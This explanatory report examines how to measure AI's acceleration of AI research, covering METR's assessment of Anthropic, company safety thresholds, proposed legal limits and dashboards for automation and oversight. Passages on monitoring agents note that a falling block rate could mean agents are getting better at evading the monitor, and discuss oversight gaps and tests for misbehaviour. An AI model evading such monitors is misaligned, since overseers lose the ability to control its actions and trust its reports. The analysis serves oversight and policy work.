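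If AI accounts for 80% of the doubling in the pace of progress, there is still more than one way to turn that share into a multiplier. One method splits the increase from 1 to 2 by addition, with 0.8 due to AI and 0.2 to everything else. Without AI, the pace today would be 1.2, so the progress multiplier is 2 divided by 1.2, or 1.67. Some people would instead add AI's 0.8 to the old pace and get 1.8, but that is how much AI would have sped up progress if nothing else had changed. A third method treats the causes as factors that multiply and splits the doubling on a logarithmic scale, which gives a factor of 2^0.8, or 1.74, for AI and 1.15 for everything else.

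| AI's share of the doubling | Pace now ÷ pace without AI | Logarithmic split | AI's gain added to the old pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1.67 | 1.74 | 1.80 |
| 50% | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 44% | 1.28 | 1.36 | 1.44 |

When AI's share is 80%, every method gives a multiplier of about 1.7 or 1.8, so the choice of method hardly matters. Uncertainty about the doubling matters more. With the logarithmic split and the same 80% share, an acceleration of 1.3 would give a multiplier of 1.2, and an acceleration of 3 would give 2.4.

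### The case for crediting computing power

The second and third rows of the table come from an argument by Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*. If AI makes researchers faster, they produce more ideas to test, and each test needs computing power, so a sensible company would give them more of it. Tadepalli uses Greenblatt's formula, which has exponents of 0.55 for labour and 0.45 for research compute. Under that formula, a company whose researchers become K times as productive should also supply K times as much research compute, as long as each additional chip costs the same as the last.

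Progress then rises by a factor of K, with labour accounting for 55% of the increase on a logarithmic scale and computing power for 45%. Tadepalli applies this split to METR's 80%, attributing 44% of the acceleration to AI and 36% to extra computing power for research, and leaving 20% unexplained. In multiplicative terms, the doubling is the product of 1.36 from AI, 1.28 from computing power and 1.15 from other causes.

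METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it saw no significant bottleneck in the supply of compute for experiments over the next twelve months. Tadepalli replies that the first claim covers only the compute used to train models, not the compute researchers use to test ideas. The second claim may be true because Anthropic can buy more compute. Some of METR's interviews support this reading. One researcher told METR that people can now "spam 10 ideas" and see what works, and another said that ideas and compute were the only remaining bottlenecks.

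Tadepalli, though, deduced this split from what a well-run company would do rather than measuring what Anthropic did. The deduction is weakest on the price of compute. Extra chips for experiments must come from a tight market or from work such as serving customers, so each one probably costs more than the last. The more the cost rises, the less compute Anthropic would have added and the larger AI's share would be. Tadepalli calculates that AI's share would reach 80% only if the cost of an additional unit rose about 2.5-fold with every doubling of research compute. If labour and compute are poor substitutes for each other, as the researchers' remarks suggest, the share would stay below 75% even with a fourfold rise.

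Nobody has published figures showing how much Anthropic's costs increase when it doubles its research compute. Todd reported that the market price of compute rose 30% over four months early in 2026, which shows that supply was tight. But a market-wide price increase is weak evidence of how one company's costs grow as it uses more compute.

Anthropic might also have been slow to move computing power to its researchers. For AI's share to reach 80% that way, Anthropic would have had to make less than a third of the adjustment the formula recommends. Tadepalli finds this implausible after a year, since dividing up computing power is one of the main decisions AI companies make.

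Both estimates may be right, but for different comparisons. Tadepalli suggests that METR may have credited AI with the extra research compute, because Anthropic would have had little use for it without AI. That is reasonable if Anthropic would have bought fewer chips without AI. But Kokotajlo and Lifland's progress multiplier compares Anthropic with a hypothetical version that has the same chips and no AI, so AI gets no credit for the extra chips. The first comparison gives a multiplier of about 1.7 and the second about 1.3 to 1.4. A regulator considering limits on research compute would want the second, because it shows how much of the pace depends on chips that could be limited.

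The choice also changes what METR's result implies about Anthropic's researchers. Cotra assumes that AI has roughly doubled the pace of AI progress without extra growth in computing power. Better algorithms supply only part of that progress, so they would have to be improving about two to three times as fast as before. If labour matters about as much as computing power, AI would have to speed up researchers by the square of that, or four to nine times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about ten, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner and holding the new pace takes more and more labour.

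A tenfold uplift is close to the twelvefold estimates in the Slack polls, a match Cotra finds striking. But if research compute grew in step with researchers' speed, as Tadepalli proposes, there is nothing to reconcile. Researchers working two to three times as fast, with two to three times the computing power, would improve algorithms two to three times as fast. Before adjusting for ideas getting harder to find, that is near the top of the range of 1.6 to 2.8 that Anthropic's code output suggested for the second quarter of 2026. Anthropic could help settle this by publishing how much its research compute has grown since October 2025.

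## Why do safety policies ask for one number?

A company that promises extra precautions once AI is speeding up its research has to decide in advance how much speedup is enough. If it promises to act when the effect is "large", its managers will argue about what that means just when they most want to release something. Some AI companies have therefore written a figure for the pace of progress into their safety policies. Anthropic's figure is two, and on 10 November 2026, five days after METR published its assessment, the company said it had reached that threshold.

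### Three companies' thresholds

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) sets a threshold for automated AI research that is crossed if Anthropic has models that could replace all of its research scientists and engineers for no more than about five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress.

Anthropic will consider the acceleration dramatic if it can "observe or expect" twice the rate of progress in overall AI capabilities. It compares the new rate with the rate it would expect without significant help from AI, and with the fastest rate it has seen without such help over at least three generations of models. It must also be plausible that automated research, rather than extra staff or computing power, accounts for a substantial part of the doubling, and likely that progress would accelerate further if the trend continued.

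OpenAI's Preparedness Framework (April 2025 version) sets its highest threshold for AI self-improvement at producing a new generation of model in "1/5th the wall-clock time" that equal progress took in 2024, and sustaining that pace for several months. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025 version) gives no figure for pace.

| | Threshold for pace | Compared with | Separate threshold for ability |
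|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Twice as fast | The rate expected without significant AI help, and the fastest extended rate seen without it | AI could replace all research scientists and engineers at up to five times the cost |
| OpenAI | Five times as fast, for several months | Its own progress in 2024 | An AI agent that does research better than human scientists |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially faster | Historical rates | AI could do all the work of any Google team improving AI, at a similar cost |

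### What Anthropic means by double

The February 2026 version of Anthropic's policy referred to compressing two years of AI progress at the 2018–2024 rate into one. Readers noticed that this could mean either that AI systems improve twice as fast or that researchers are twice as productive. In the policy's change log, Anthropic (2026) says it rewrote the definition in April to make clear that it meant the improvement of AI systems. Had it meant productivity, the company would already have passed the threshold by its staff's estimates, which in March put their median uplift at fourfold.

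Anthropic illustrates the difference with an example. Suppose that in a normal year a company trains its models with three times as much computing power as the year before, and its algorithms become three times as efficient. Together these are worth a ninefold increase in computing power. Two such years are worth an 81-fold increase (9 × 9), so doubling the rate of progress means achieving that in one year.

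If computing power still only triples, algorithms have to supply the other factor of 27, which is three normal years of algorithmic progress in one. Under Greenblatt's formula, with research compute fixed, researchers would have to work about 7.4 times as fast to achieve that. An engineer who hears that the company's limit is "two" could easily think the limit is much closer than it is.

The definition is still ambiguous. "The rate we'd expect" without AI could mean the rate Anthropic would achieve today with its present staff and chips but no AI assistance. The threshold would then be a progress multiplier of two, while METR's estimates imply only about 1.7 and Tadepalli's imply less. The phrase could also mean the rate if the old trend had continued. The threshold would then be a doubling of the observed rate, and METR estimates that acceleration at about two. The second, looser reading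 fits the rest of the definition better. If the multiplier had to be two, AI would account for the whole doubling, and Anthropic would have no reason to add that AI need only account for a substantial part of it.

### From "less than two" to "met"

Anthropic published a risk report in August that covered its models as of 15 July. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said that Claude was writing a "large majority" of the code the company merged, and that AI had made its research significantly faster but not yet twice as fast.

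*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version's central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, which are measures that should change before the scores of finished models do. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

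The public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than two. But a reader told only that the figure was below two might have guessed 1.5, and would not have known that the company thought it might have crossed the threshold.

In its review of the report, published on 5 November, METR concluded that the July models had plausibly crossed the threshold but agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from them was low. These judgements are compatible because METR treats the threshold as an early warning that should be crossed before the danger arrives. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) adds that most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards thinking Anthropic had not crossed the threshold in July.

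Meanwhile, Anthropic was revising the prospectus for its share sale. On 26 October it warned investors that it might not identify a significant acceleration until after it had happened. On 2 November it added that this had happened before, and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In its 10 November filing, it said that it had met the threshold, and that it had based this judgement on "what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress", not on what it had observed from current models.

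A day earlier, the company had released Claude Mythos 5.2 and said in the system card that it did not think the model had met the threshold, though it was uncertain. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the company's research is heading.

The difference affects what Anthropic has to do next. It has promised an outside review of any risk report that covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out important information, and it calls a model highly capable if it concludes that the model crosses this threshold. If the company has crossed the threshold only because of what it expects, and no existing model has crossed it, it isn't clear that the promise applies yet.

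Anthropic's plans for this threshold include ambitious security projects, which it had launched by April. It also plans to log all critical AI development and use AI to search the logs for threats, including suspicious behaviour by staff or by AI systems. Anthropic recommends a stricter standard for the industry as a whole, which would require a strong argument that even the best-resourced states could not misuse or steal the models, but it says it can't commit to that alone.

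*Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reported on 30 November that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that its safety and security measures could keep up. Crossing the threshold didn't by itself require the pause, because Anthropic's promises to hold back at this point depend on its competitors. If it has a clear lead, it will delay its work as needed until it can make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained. If it is confident that competitors are following its recommendations for the industry, it aims to do the same. It also reserves the right to pause whenever it sees fit.

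### A cut at 2 when the answer is 1.3 to 3

METR's best estimate for October was about two, and it would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3. Suppose this range has a 90% chance of containing the true figure, and the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. A best estimate of 1.97 would then mean a 48% chance that the pace had at least doubled, and a best estimate of 2.03 would mean a 52% chance. A company that only compares its best estimate with the threshold would do nothing in the first case and start precautions in the second, though it knows almost the same thing in both.

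The outcome depends far more on how sure the company has to be. Under the same assumptions, the table shows how high the best estimate must be before the precautions start.

| When the precautions start | Best estimate needed |
|---|---|
| Unless the company is 90% sure that the pace has not doubled | 1.4 |
| When a doubling is more likely than not | 2.0 |
| Only when the company is 90% sure that the pace has doubled | 2.8 |

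Almost all of METR's range lies between 1.4 and 2.8, so whether it counts as evidence of a doubling depends almost entirely on how much confidence is required. Anthropic requires only that AI "plausibly" be the cause of a doubling, and it has not said how confident it must be that the doubling happened.

A threshold is far more useful when the estimate is nowhere near it. If OpenAI were moving at the pace METR found at Anthropic, even a rough estimate would show that it was below its own threshold of five. But with a threshold that high, OpenAI also gets its warning much later.

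### What a number is good for

Thresholds without a number get harder to apply as models improve. Until February 2026, Anthropic also had a threshold for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. On 10 February it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it, but said that this was getting harder to rule out with confidence and required judgements "more subjective than we would like". METR later found serious flaws in the staff survey behind the company's case. A pace of progress can, at least in principle, be calculated from data that others can check.

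METR was able to check the August report because Anthropic had committed to a threshold of two. Anthropic had to say which side of two it was on, and METR could compare that answer with the private figures. If the threshold had been "substantially faster", which is Google DeepMind's wording, Anthropic could have called its position a matter of interpretation. Vague wording isn't always more lenient, though. Nearly every value in METR's range would count as substantially faster by ordinary standards, so a company that read that wording literally might have had to act well before it reached a doubling.

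With a number, readers can also compare one report with the next. Mowshowitz traces the estimates for Anthropic from at least 1.5 in late September to 1.9 in November, but part of that rise came from adding unreleased models to the calculation. Such comparisons are useful only if the company recalculates the old figures whenever it changes the method.

Lawmakers also want numbers because courts and companies need to be able to tell whether somebody has broken a rule. A drink-driving limit, for example, gives everyone fair notice and spares the courts an argument about who was drunk, even though a driver just over the limit is hardly more dangerous than one just under it. But the limit relies on a machine whose errors are far smaller than the differences in alcohol level between drivers, and no such machine exists for measuring the pace of AI research.

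### How a number goes wrong

Whoever calculates a figure that triggers burdensome duties has a reason to want a particular result. At Anthropic, staff experts draft the risk assessment, and the chief executive and the "responsible scaling officer" approve it. The officer also settles questions about how to interpret the policy. Anthropic also built the main index of progress, and its share sale and safety policy gave it reasons to bias the figure in opposite directions.

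In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz expects companies to move or work around a threshold if a model technically crosses it but seems harmless, and to act if a model is obviously dangerous but hasn't technically crossed it. He calls this both good and bad news. He would prefer companies to honour thresholds even when they think a case "should not count", because commitments made in advance are meant to guard against last-minute excuses. The November statement is some evidence against his prediction that companies will avoid their thresholds, since Anthropic declared the threshold met when it could have kept calling the evidence uncertain.

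The ratio also depends on the choice of baseline. METR's chart shows Anthropic's index rising by about 29 points a year recently and about 15 a year before that, a ratio of 1.9. But Anthropic's policy refers to the fastest extended progress without significant AI help. If three earlier generations of models had improved at 17 points a year, the ratio would be 1.7. If AI tools were already making the earlier work 10% faster, the rate without them would have been 13.6 points a year, and the ratio would be 2.1. Both adjustments are hypothetical but plausible, and a company that wanted a particular answer could find respectable reasons for either.

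Two-decimal figures such as 1.97 also suggest more knowledge than anyone has. Brinsa quotes Sam McCandlish, Anthropic co-founder and responsible scaling officer, as writing that AI is speeding up the company's research "but it's hard to say exactly how much". Although that view is reasonable for a researcher, it is awkward for the person who has to say whether the speedup is more than twofold.

Test scores also lag because they measure finished models. By the time they show that the pace has doubled, the research that doubled it is months old. Anthropic therefore allows itself to act on what it expects, which seems right for an early warning. But outsiders can't check expectations the way they can check test scores. Anthropic removed its forecasts from METR's assessment, and the November filing doesn't name the future models the company has in mind or give the size or timing of the acceleration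 it expects from them.

### A speed limit in law

GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that company frameworks like Anthropic's served as a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. MINT Research's *Regulation and Frontier Governance* (2026) records that in July 2026, 1,134 employees of companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta signed a letter asking the US government for a way to pace AI development, and that OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it.

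The SAFE AI Act, a proposal in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and even let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow. Transformer, a publication about AI policy, described it in *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). The proposal was still a discussion draft and had one Republican backer in early December. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. In that time, a company moving at twice its old pace would make three years' worth of its old progress.

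A legal limit on growth would depend much more on a measure of pace than Anthropic's policy does, because a regulator would have to compare companies, while Anthropic compares itself only with its own past. A regulator would also have to decide whether to count unreleased models. If they didn't count, a company could stay within the limit by withholding its best model, which could still help to build the next one. METR's assessment dated each unreleased model from the day most Anthropic employees could use it, and a regulator could do the same.

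Companies would also have a strong reason to score badly. A firm near the limit could stop preparing its models for the tests in the official index, so its measured progress would slow while its models improved as quickly as before. Government evaluators inside the company might notice, which is a good argument for putting the limit and the evaluators in the same bill.

Many rules don't need a rate. An older bill from Senators John Thune and Amy Klobuchar, for example, relies on technical standards and companies certifying themselves.

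### Ranges, extra triggers and outside judgement

A policy could state the range and tie precautions to several points along it instead of using a single cut-off. Under the same assumptions as before, a best estimate of two with METR's range means an 87% chance that the pace is at least 1.5 times the old one. If Anthropic had set a first threshold at 1.5, with some of the precautions attached, its staff could have agreed in October that they had crossed it. They could then have kept debating whether they had reached two, but fewer precautions would have depended on the answer. Anthropic says it may be sensible to add earlier or more easily measured thresholds with lighter requirements.

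Companies can also use several triggers, any one of which is enough. All three companies do this to some extent, since each has one threshold for what AI can do and another for pace. The August report shows why this is useful. Model 2, an unreleased system, scored only 1.5 points higher than the public models on Anthropic's index, which Mowshowitz estimates is about a month of progress. But on a test of whether models could stand in for Anthropic's researchers, it scored 62.8%, compared with 50.3% for Claude Mythos 5. Anyone watching only the index would have missed the improvement that matters most for automating research.

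Extra triggers bring more false alarms. If each of three triggers has a 10% chance of a false alarm, and they fail independently, there is a 27% chance of at least one false alarm. A company that gets frequent alarms will be tempted to ignore them. This is a better reason to attach mild precautions to most of the triggers than to have only one trigger.

Anthropic's two triggers also miss a company that doubles its pace purely by buying chips and hiring people. That makes sense for Anthropic, which is concerned with acceleration that feeds on itself. But a government worried about having too little time to respond would probably care about the doubling whatever its cause.

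The third alternative is to let informed outsiders judge. Anthropic's policy requires reviewers with no financial interest in the company, gives them a nearly unredacted report and asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. METR has shown that such reviews can have an effect. After it criticised the February risk report, METR issued an updated review and expected Anthropic to change the public report to match. In November METR said that the risk was low and that the threshold had plausibly been crossed, which no single figure could have conveyed.

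But judgement can't easily replace the threshold. Experts disagree, and Anthropic concedes that people may have very different views of what a good risk assessment looks like. METR's team was not unanimous about the doubling. Cotra read the public assessment as showing that Anthropic had already crossed the line, four days before the company said so and for different reasons. A reviewer who finds that a company should act also can't make it act unless somebody has agreed beforehand what follows from the finding.

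Outsiders also know only what the company chooses to share. Mowshowitz suggests that Congress should subpoena Anthropic for the full report, which would let officials check the forecasts themselves.

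## What would a dashboard for AI research automation show, and where would it fail?

METR could assess only what Anthropic let it see, and Anthropic decided how much of the result the public could read. Outsiders would learn more if every AI company regularly reported the same set of measures. In March 2026, Chan and colleagues made the most developed proposal of this kind. Of their fourteen measures, five would come from experiments on AI systems, two from staff surveys, three from records of day-to-day work, and four from facts about the organisation, such as its headcount and budget.

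### The oversight gap

The proposal covers how much of the research AI does, how fast AI is progressing, and how well people oversee the work. Chan and colleagues define oversight as understanding the research and using that understanding to control it, for example by checking AI's output for errors. The oversight gap is the amount of oversight the research needs minus the amount people achieve.

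Suppose a laboratory's experiments need 100 hours of checking a month and its staff do 80, leaving a gap of 20 hours. Coding agents then triple the number of experiments. The experiments now need 300 hours of checking, and the staff, who spend less time writing code, do 150. They spend almost twice as long checking as before, but the gap has grown from 20 hours to 150.

Real companies can't measure the gap this neatly. An hour of checking by someone who knows the code is worth more than an hour by someone who doesn't, and people disagree about how much checking is enough. Chan and colleagues therefore look for signs that the need for oversight is rising or falling, rather than trying to measure its level.

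Automation could narrow the gap because agents leave detailed logs, can work under constant monitoring that people would resent, and free researchers to spend more time checking. It could also widen it because agents produce more work to check, companies may employ fewer people to check it, and researchers who no longer write code may lose the knowledge they need to spot mistakes.

There is some evidence for that loss of knowledge. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) cites a randomised experiment by Shen and Tamkin on developers learning a new programming library. Those who used AI understood the library less well, were worse at reading and debugging code, and were not significantly faster on average. Experienced researchers may lose less than these learners did. But the paper also quotes the OpenAI researcher Daniel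 Selsam: "I myself barely look at raw code anymore."

### Six of the fourteen measures

Staff surveys are the easiest measure to collect. Chan and colleagues suggest asking researchers how much AI speeds up each kind of task, how many hours a week it saves them, and whether it could replace a newly hired junior researcher. Comparing teams could show whether AI helps capabilities researchers more than safety researchers. These surveys will have the same weaknesses as the ones METR criticised. They can also miss the biggest gains, because researchers may stop thinking of a task as part of their job once AI has taken it over.

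A company can use AI software to classify what is on researchers' screens and measure how they divide their time. Writing code, designing experiments and attending meetings would count separately from prompting AI and reviewing its output. At Anthropic, this would show how much of their time researchers now spend coding, one of the numbers missing from Kwa's estimate of researcher uplift. The share they spent coding before AI matters more to Kwa's answer, but the software couldn't supply it unless the company had kept records. The software would also miss ideas that come to people on a walk, and it can't show how tiring an hour of review is. Some staff would object to a program that watches their screens.

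Compute efficiency, which Epoch AI also uses to measure software progress, is the yearly fall in the computing power needed to reach a fixed test score. It is the most direct measure of progress among the six, but it doesn't show whether the best achievable score is rising. A company could keep reducing the computing power needed to score 50% on a test while its best model stays at 75%.

Efficiency gains can also depend on the size of a company's training runs. Chan and colleagues cite a comparison in which the transformer, the design behind today's language models, was 6.3 times as efficient as an older design called the LSTM in small training runs and 26 times as efficient in runs about 30 times larger. A company that buys more chips may therefore get more out of an old idea, and its efficiency figure will rise even though its researchers and their AI tools have invented nothing.

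The distribution of compute is how a company divides its computing power among training, experiments, AI for its own staff, and AI for its customers. If the staff's share grows much faster than the customers' share, the company is probably automating its research and not simply expanding. The same figures would help with the dispute over Anthropic's acceleration, in which Tadepalli argues that extra research compute explains much of the speedup METR attributes to AI.

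Capital share is the percentage of research spending that goes on computing. A company that spends $45 million on computing and $55 million on staff and everything else has a capital share of 45%. If AI takes over work that people used to do, the share should rise. But a 30% increase in chip prices would also raise it, to about 52%, if the company bought the same things as before. A huge training run would raise it too.

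The last of the six measures is the rate of defects in AI-produced work, broken down by how closely people reviewed it. A company would randomly sample code changes, experiment analyses, and logs of how its staff and agents monitored training runs. For each item, it would record whether a person had checked it, how much AI had helped with the checking, how serious any defect was, and how long the defect took to find. Chan and colleagues list this as the only measure that tracks the oversight gap directly. It's also among the hardest to collect, because people and AI often write different parts of the same file, and two scientists can disagree about whether an analysis is wrong.

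### Why use them together

A change in one measure can have several explanations, and a second measure can often rule some of them out. If capital share rises from 45% to 70%, the distribution of compute will show whether the extra money went to agents for the staff or to one large training run. If compute efficiency is improving quickly, researchers' time records will show whether AI is doing more of their work or whether they are working much as before and have had a good year.

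Combining measures still leaves some ambiguity. Chan and colleagues warn that AI could do nearly all the work of research while one human task, such as choosing the overall direction, still limits progress. Every measure of automation would then be high, but progress would continue at an ordinary pace. Automating that last task might speed up progress enormously while barely changing the automation figures.

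### Two companies with the same multiplier

Two imaginary companies, Alder and Birch, show what the separate measures add. Each has 100 researchers who work 160 hours a month, and AI doubles each company's rate of progress.

| | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| Progress multiplier | 2 | 2 |
| AI-written changes merged in a month | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Changes that a person reviewed | 3,600 | 1,200 |
| Average time per review | 40 minutes | 10 minutes |
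| Share of researchers' time spent on review | 15% | 1.25% |
| Defects per 100 reviewed changes | 2 | 6 |
| Defects per 100 unreviewed changes | 7 | 9 |
| Changes with a defect | 100 | 324 |

Someone who sees only the multiplier has no reason to worry about one company more than the other. But Birch is adding more than three times as many faulty changes to its code, and the people there who could explain that code each spend about two hours a month looking at it. Some of the faults may end up in the next model. Bodkin and colleagues point out that the company may never notice such flaws, and that fixing them is expensive because the model has to be trained again.

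The table also gives a rough estimate of the slowdown from better oversight. If Birch reviewed as much as Alder, its researchers would spend another 2,200 hours a month on review, leaving about 14% less time for everything else. By Greenblatt's formula, with research compute fixed, Birch's multiplier would fall from 2 to about 1.84. This probably overestimates the slowdown, since Birch would also spend less time repairing faults. Its managers might well accept the slowdown in return for better oversight, but they can't consider that tradeoff if they track only the multiplier.

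These defect rates are accurate only if someone has found every defect. A company that reviews less will also find a smaller share of its mistakes. Suppose Alder finds 90 of its 100 faulty changes and Birch finds 81 of its 324. Birch would then report a lower defect rate than Alder. Random samples help only if both companies inspect them equally carefully, which is one reason to have outsiders inspect them.

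### What SPACE and the proposal each leave out

Chan and colleagues didn't design their fourteen measures around SPACE, but most organisations that adopt them will already use a framework like it to measure their developers. The table sorts the measures into SPACE's five dimensions.

| SPACE dimension | Measures for AI research automation |
|---|---|
| Satisfaction and well-being | None |
| Performance | Compute efficiency; defects by level of review |
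| Activity | How researchers divide their time |
| Communication and collaboration | None |
| Efficiency and flow | Staff surveys of AI use and time saved |
| No counterpart in SPACE | AI's scores on research tasks; comparisons of AI, people and mixed teams; headcount and performance of researchers; distribution of compute; capital share; AI's part in high-stakes decisions; lists of what AI may do without approval; tests of oversight; tests for misbehaviour; records of real misbehaviour |

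Ten of the fourteen have no counterpart in SPACE because SPACE describes how people work, while these ten describe what AI can do, what it is allowed to do and what resources the company gives it. SPACE covers code review, but as a form of teamwork. A team could have quick, friendly reviews and satisfied reviewers even if nobody on it understands the code.

The proposal's omissions matter too, because people have to oversee the automated research. None of its suggested survey questions asks whether researchers are exhausted or still enjoy their work, though adding one would take almost no effort. The proposal counts collaboration only as a category of time, alongside meetings.

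Reports from OpenAI and Anthropic suggest that collaboration is changing. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) presents a fall in requests for help on one of its main technical support channels as a sign that agents are removing a bottleneck. Several teams also saw fewer people at their sessions for helping researchers with experiments, and one team stopped holding them. Researchers are presumably getting unstuck faster, but the colleagues who used to answer their questions also heard what was going wrong across the company, and they may hear less of it now. In Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, an employee writes that work used to run on small favours between people, and that Claude is faster but each request to it is "a lost bid for human collaboration".

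### What companies already publish

Anthropic released its own small dashboard in September 2026. Bodkin and colleagues report its best-known figures: in August, Claude "led" 26% of the company's research and development work, and AI at least "collaborated" on more than 90%. Epoch AI devised the scale these levels come from. At the "leads" level, AI completes most of a task from a high-level request while a person supervises, corrects and approves. Bodkin and colleagues object that a person can do all of that without understanding the result.

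According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Claude led less than 1% of Anthropic's internal AI research and development in February and did none of it fully on its own in August. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from July's work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories at several levels of detail. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude graded how far AI had automated it.

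This is a much better basis for an estimate than staff impressions, but its obvious weakness is that Claude is judging its own contribution. The share of tasks Claude led also doesn't measure speedup. If the 26% had been one-hour tasks and the rest had taken a week each, Claude would have led only a tiny part of the work by time.

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* also covers oversight of agents and the allocation of compute. IT之家 reports that one monitoring system checks agents' actions before they happen and blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion agent decisions in August, or over 20,000. Another system reviews agents' finished work and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for a closer look. People read about 50 of those, or one in 2,000.

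The compute figures cover a single week, 13 to 20 July. Anthropic cautions that safety research usually needs less compute than training frontier models, so safety research's share of compute doesn't show how much effort the company puts into it. Headcount or researchers' time would be a better measure.

OpenAI had published its own figures eleven days earlier. By mid-August, its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays (eight hours of an agent running) for every human workday. Before June, agents had run for less total time than staff worked. The median researcher by agent use was using more than $600 of AI a day at the prices customers pay, and the researcher at the 90th percentile more than $7,000. Researchers who ran experiments were each running more of them than at any time since tracking began in January 2025.

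OpenAI attributes some of the rise in experiments to having more compute, and it expects overall progress to speed up less than the individual measures do. It also reports that, over six months, people had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. High-level planning was still a minimal part of what agents did.

OpenAI's figures show why it is useful to see how a company divides its compute. On 7 August, OpenAI restricted training and experiments on its Astra models for security reasons. Over the next week, Astra's compute use in the workloads OpenAI analysed fell by 59.2%, but other models' use rose by 17.2%, offsetting about 85% of that fall. These percentages imply that total use fell by only about 2%, so a regulator who saw only the total would have missed the restriction. The regulator would have thought that research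 had slowed sharply if they had seen only Astra's figures.

The closest either company comes to reporting defects by level of review is an analysis in *When AI builds itself*. Anthropic estimates that its automated reviewer would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai if it had read every change. This is useful, but it covers only bugs that had already caused incidents, so it doesn't show how many faults are in the code now or how many of them a person missed.

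The two companies' figures also don't show which has automated more, because Anthropic reports the share of tasks that AI leads, while OpenAI reports how long agents run. OpenAI classified its agents' work using Epoch AI's list of research tasks, and Anthropic used Epoch AI's automation scale. Their reports would have much more in common if both companies used both the list and the scale.

### When is a reading too high?

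Bodkin and colleagues raise the most serious objection to a dashboard, which is that no value of these measures signals too much risk. They ask what a company should do if, say, AI leads 26% of its research. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI has set a level of its published measures at which it would limit its work, and Anthropic's formal threshold for the pace of progress doesn't depend on them.

The monitoring figures are hard to interpret. If Anthropic's system blocked one action in 5,000 next year, up from one in 47,000, agents might be behaving worse, or the company might have tightened its rules. If the rate fell to one in a million, agents might be behaving better, or they might be better at evading the monitor. Chan and colleagues add that many of their measures lag behind events, so a worrying trend may appear only after the best time to act.

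How analysts calculate a measure can also change what they conclude. Bodkin and colleagues examined code review in open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between the first quarter of 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI use, as in 2024. Tracking only that share would have made oversight look steady, but comments per thousand lines fell to 46% of their earlier level for those changes and to 36% for changes with signs of AI use.

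Bodkin and colleagues think this suggests that reviewers are paying less attention. That may be so, but if AI writes twice as many lines to do the same job, a reviewer who makes the same comments as before will make half as many per line. Reviewers also looked at a smaller share of AI-assisted changes than of human ones, with a typical gap of about eight percentage points, but the gap disappeared when the analysis gave each contributor equal weight.

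A dashboard can be useful even without exact thresholds for danger. Doctors use blood pressure although no exact value separates health from illness, and they learned which readings were dangerous by following patients for years. AI companies could begin by investigating any sudden change in defects or review time, and set firmer limits once they know what usually follows. But catastrophic failures are too rare to learn from in the same way, and companies may have little time to learn.

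### Secrecy, cost and selective reporting

Companies will be most reluctant to publish some of the most informative measures. Chan and colleagues rate staff surveys as low in sensitivity and the distribution of compute as high. Publishing the distribution of compute would show competitors how much computing power a company has and how productively it uses it. In 2024, many leading companies stopped disclosing how much compute they used for pretraining. Defect rates fall in between, since a high rate would embarrass a company but reveal little to its rivals.

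Toner and colleagues add that companies have an incentive to share information that supports a particular story, for example to attract investors. Chan and colleagues worry that a company might instead understate automation because it fears government intervention. A company that wanted to please both audiences could publish accurate figures showing high agent output and reassuring oversight, but omit the defect rate that connects them.

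Tracking defects also costs more than running surveys. A survey needs only a list of questions and staff willing to keep answering them, while tracking defects requires a system that labels AI-written work, follows it for months and records who reviewed it. Toner and colleagues think companies often have little reason to spend much on collecting such information. A law could force companies to collect it, but Toner and colleagues warn that strict legal requirements could make them more careful about what they share, for example by giving their lawyers more say over it. One option in their report is a two-tier system, with detailed figures for the government and general ones for the public.

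### Too many numbers, and then one

A full dashboard would be large. If a company reported defects for three kinds of work, three levels of review and three degrees of severity, that measure alone would require 27 figures every quarter. Chan and colleagues propose thirteen other measures. Toner and colleagues' workshop also produced a list of fourteen, which only partly overlaps with theirs. For example, it includes the gap between the models that companies use internally and those they release, which Chan and colleagues don't list.

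Readers will simplify a dashboard for themselves. Anthropic presented three kinds of measurement in September, but the headlines of Campbell (2026), *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*, and KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work building its next* give only the automation figure. That is reasonable, since a headline has no room for a table, but it leaves out the fact that people read one in 2,000 flagged transcripts.

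Globaia simplifies more carefully on its public page about AI risk. It displays "~2×" in large type for METR's finding about Anthropic. Next to that figure, it gives METR's wider range of 1.3 to 3 and notes that the share of the speedup due to AI is uncertain and that AI is mostly assisting researchers, not yet working on its own. Someone who reads only the large type will remember "twice as fast", but the qualifications are easy to find.

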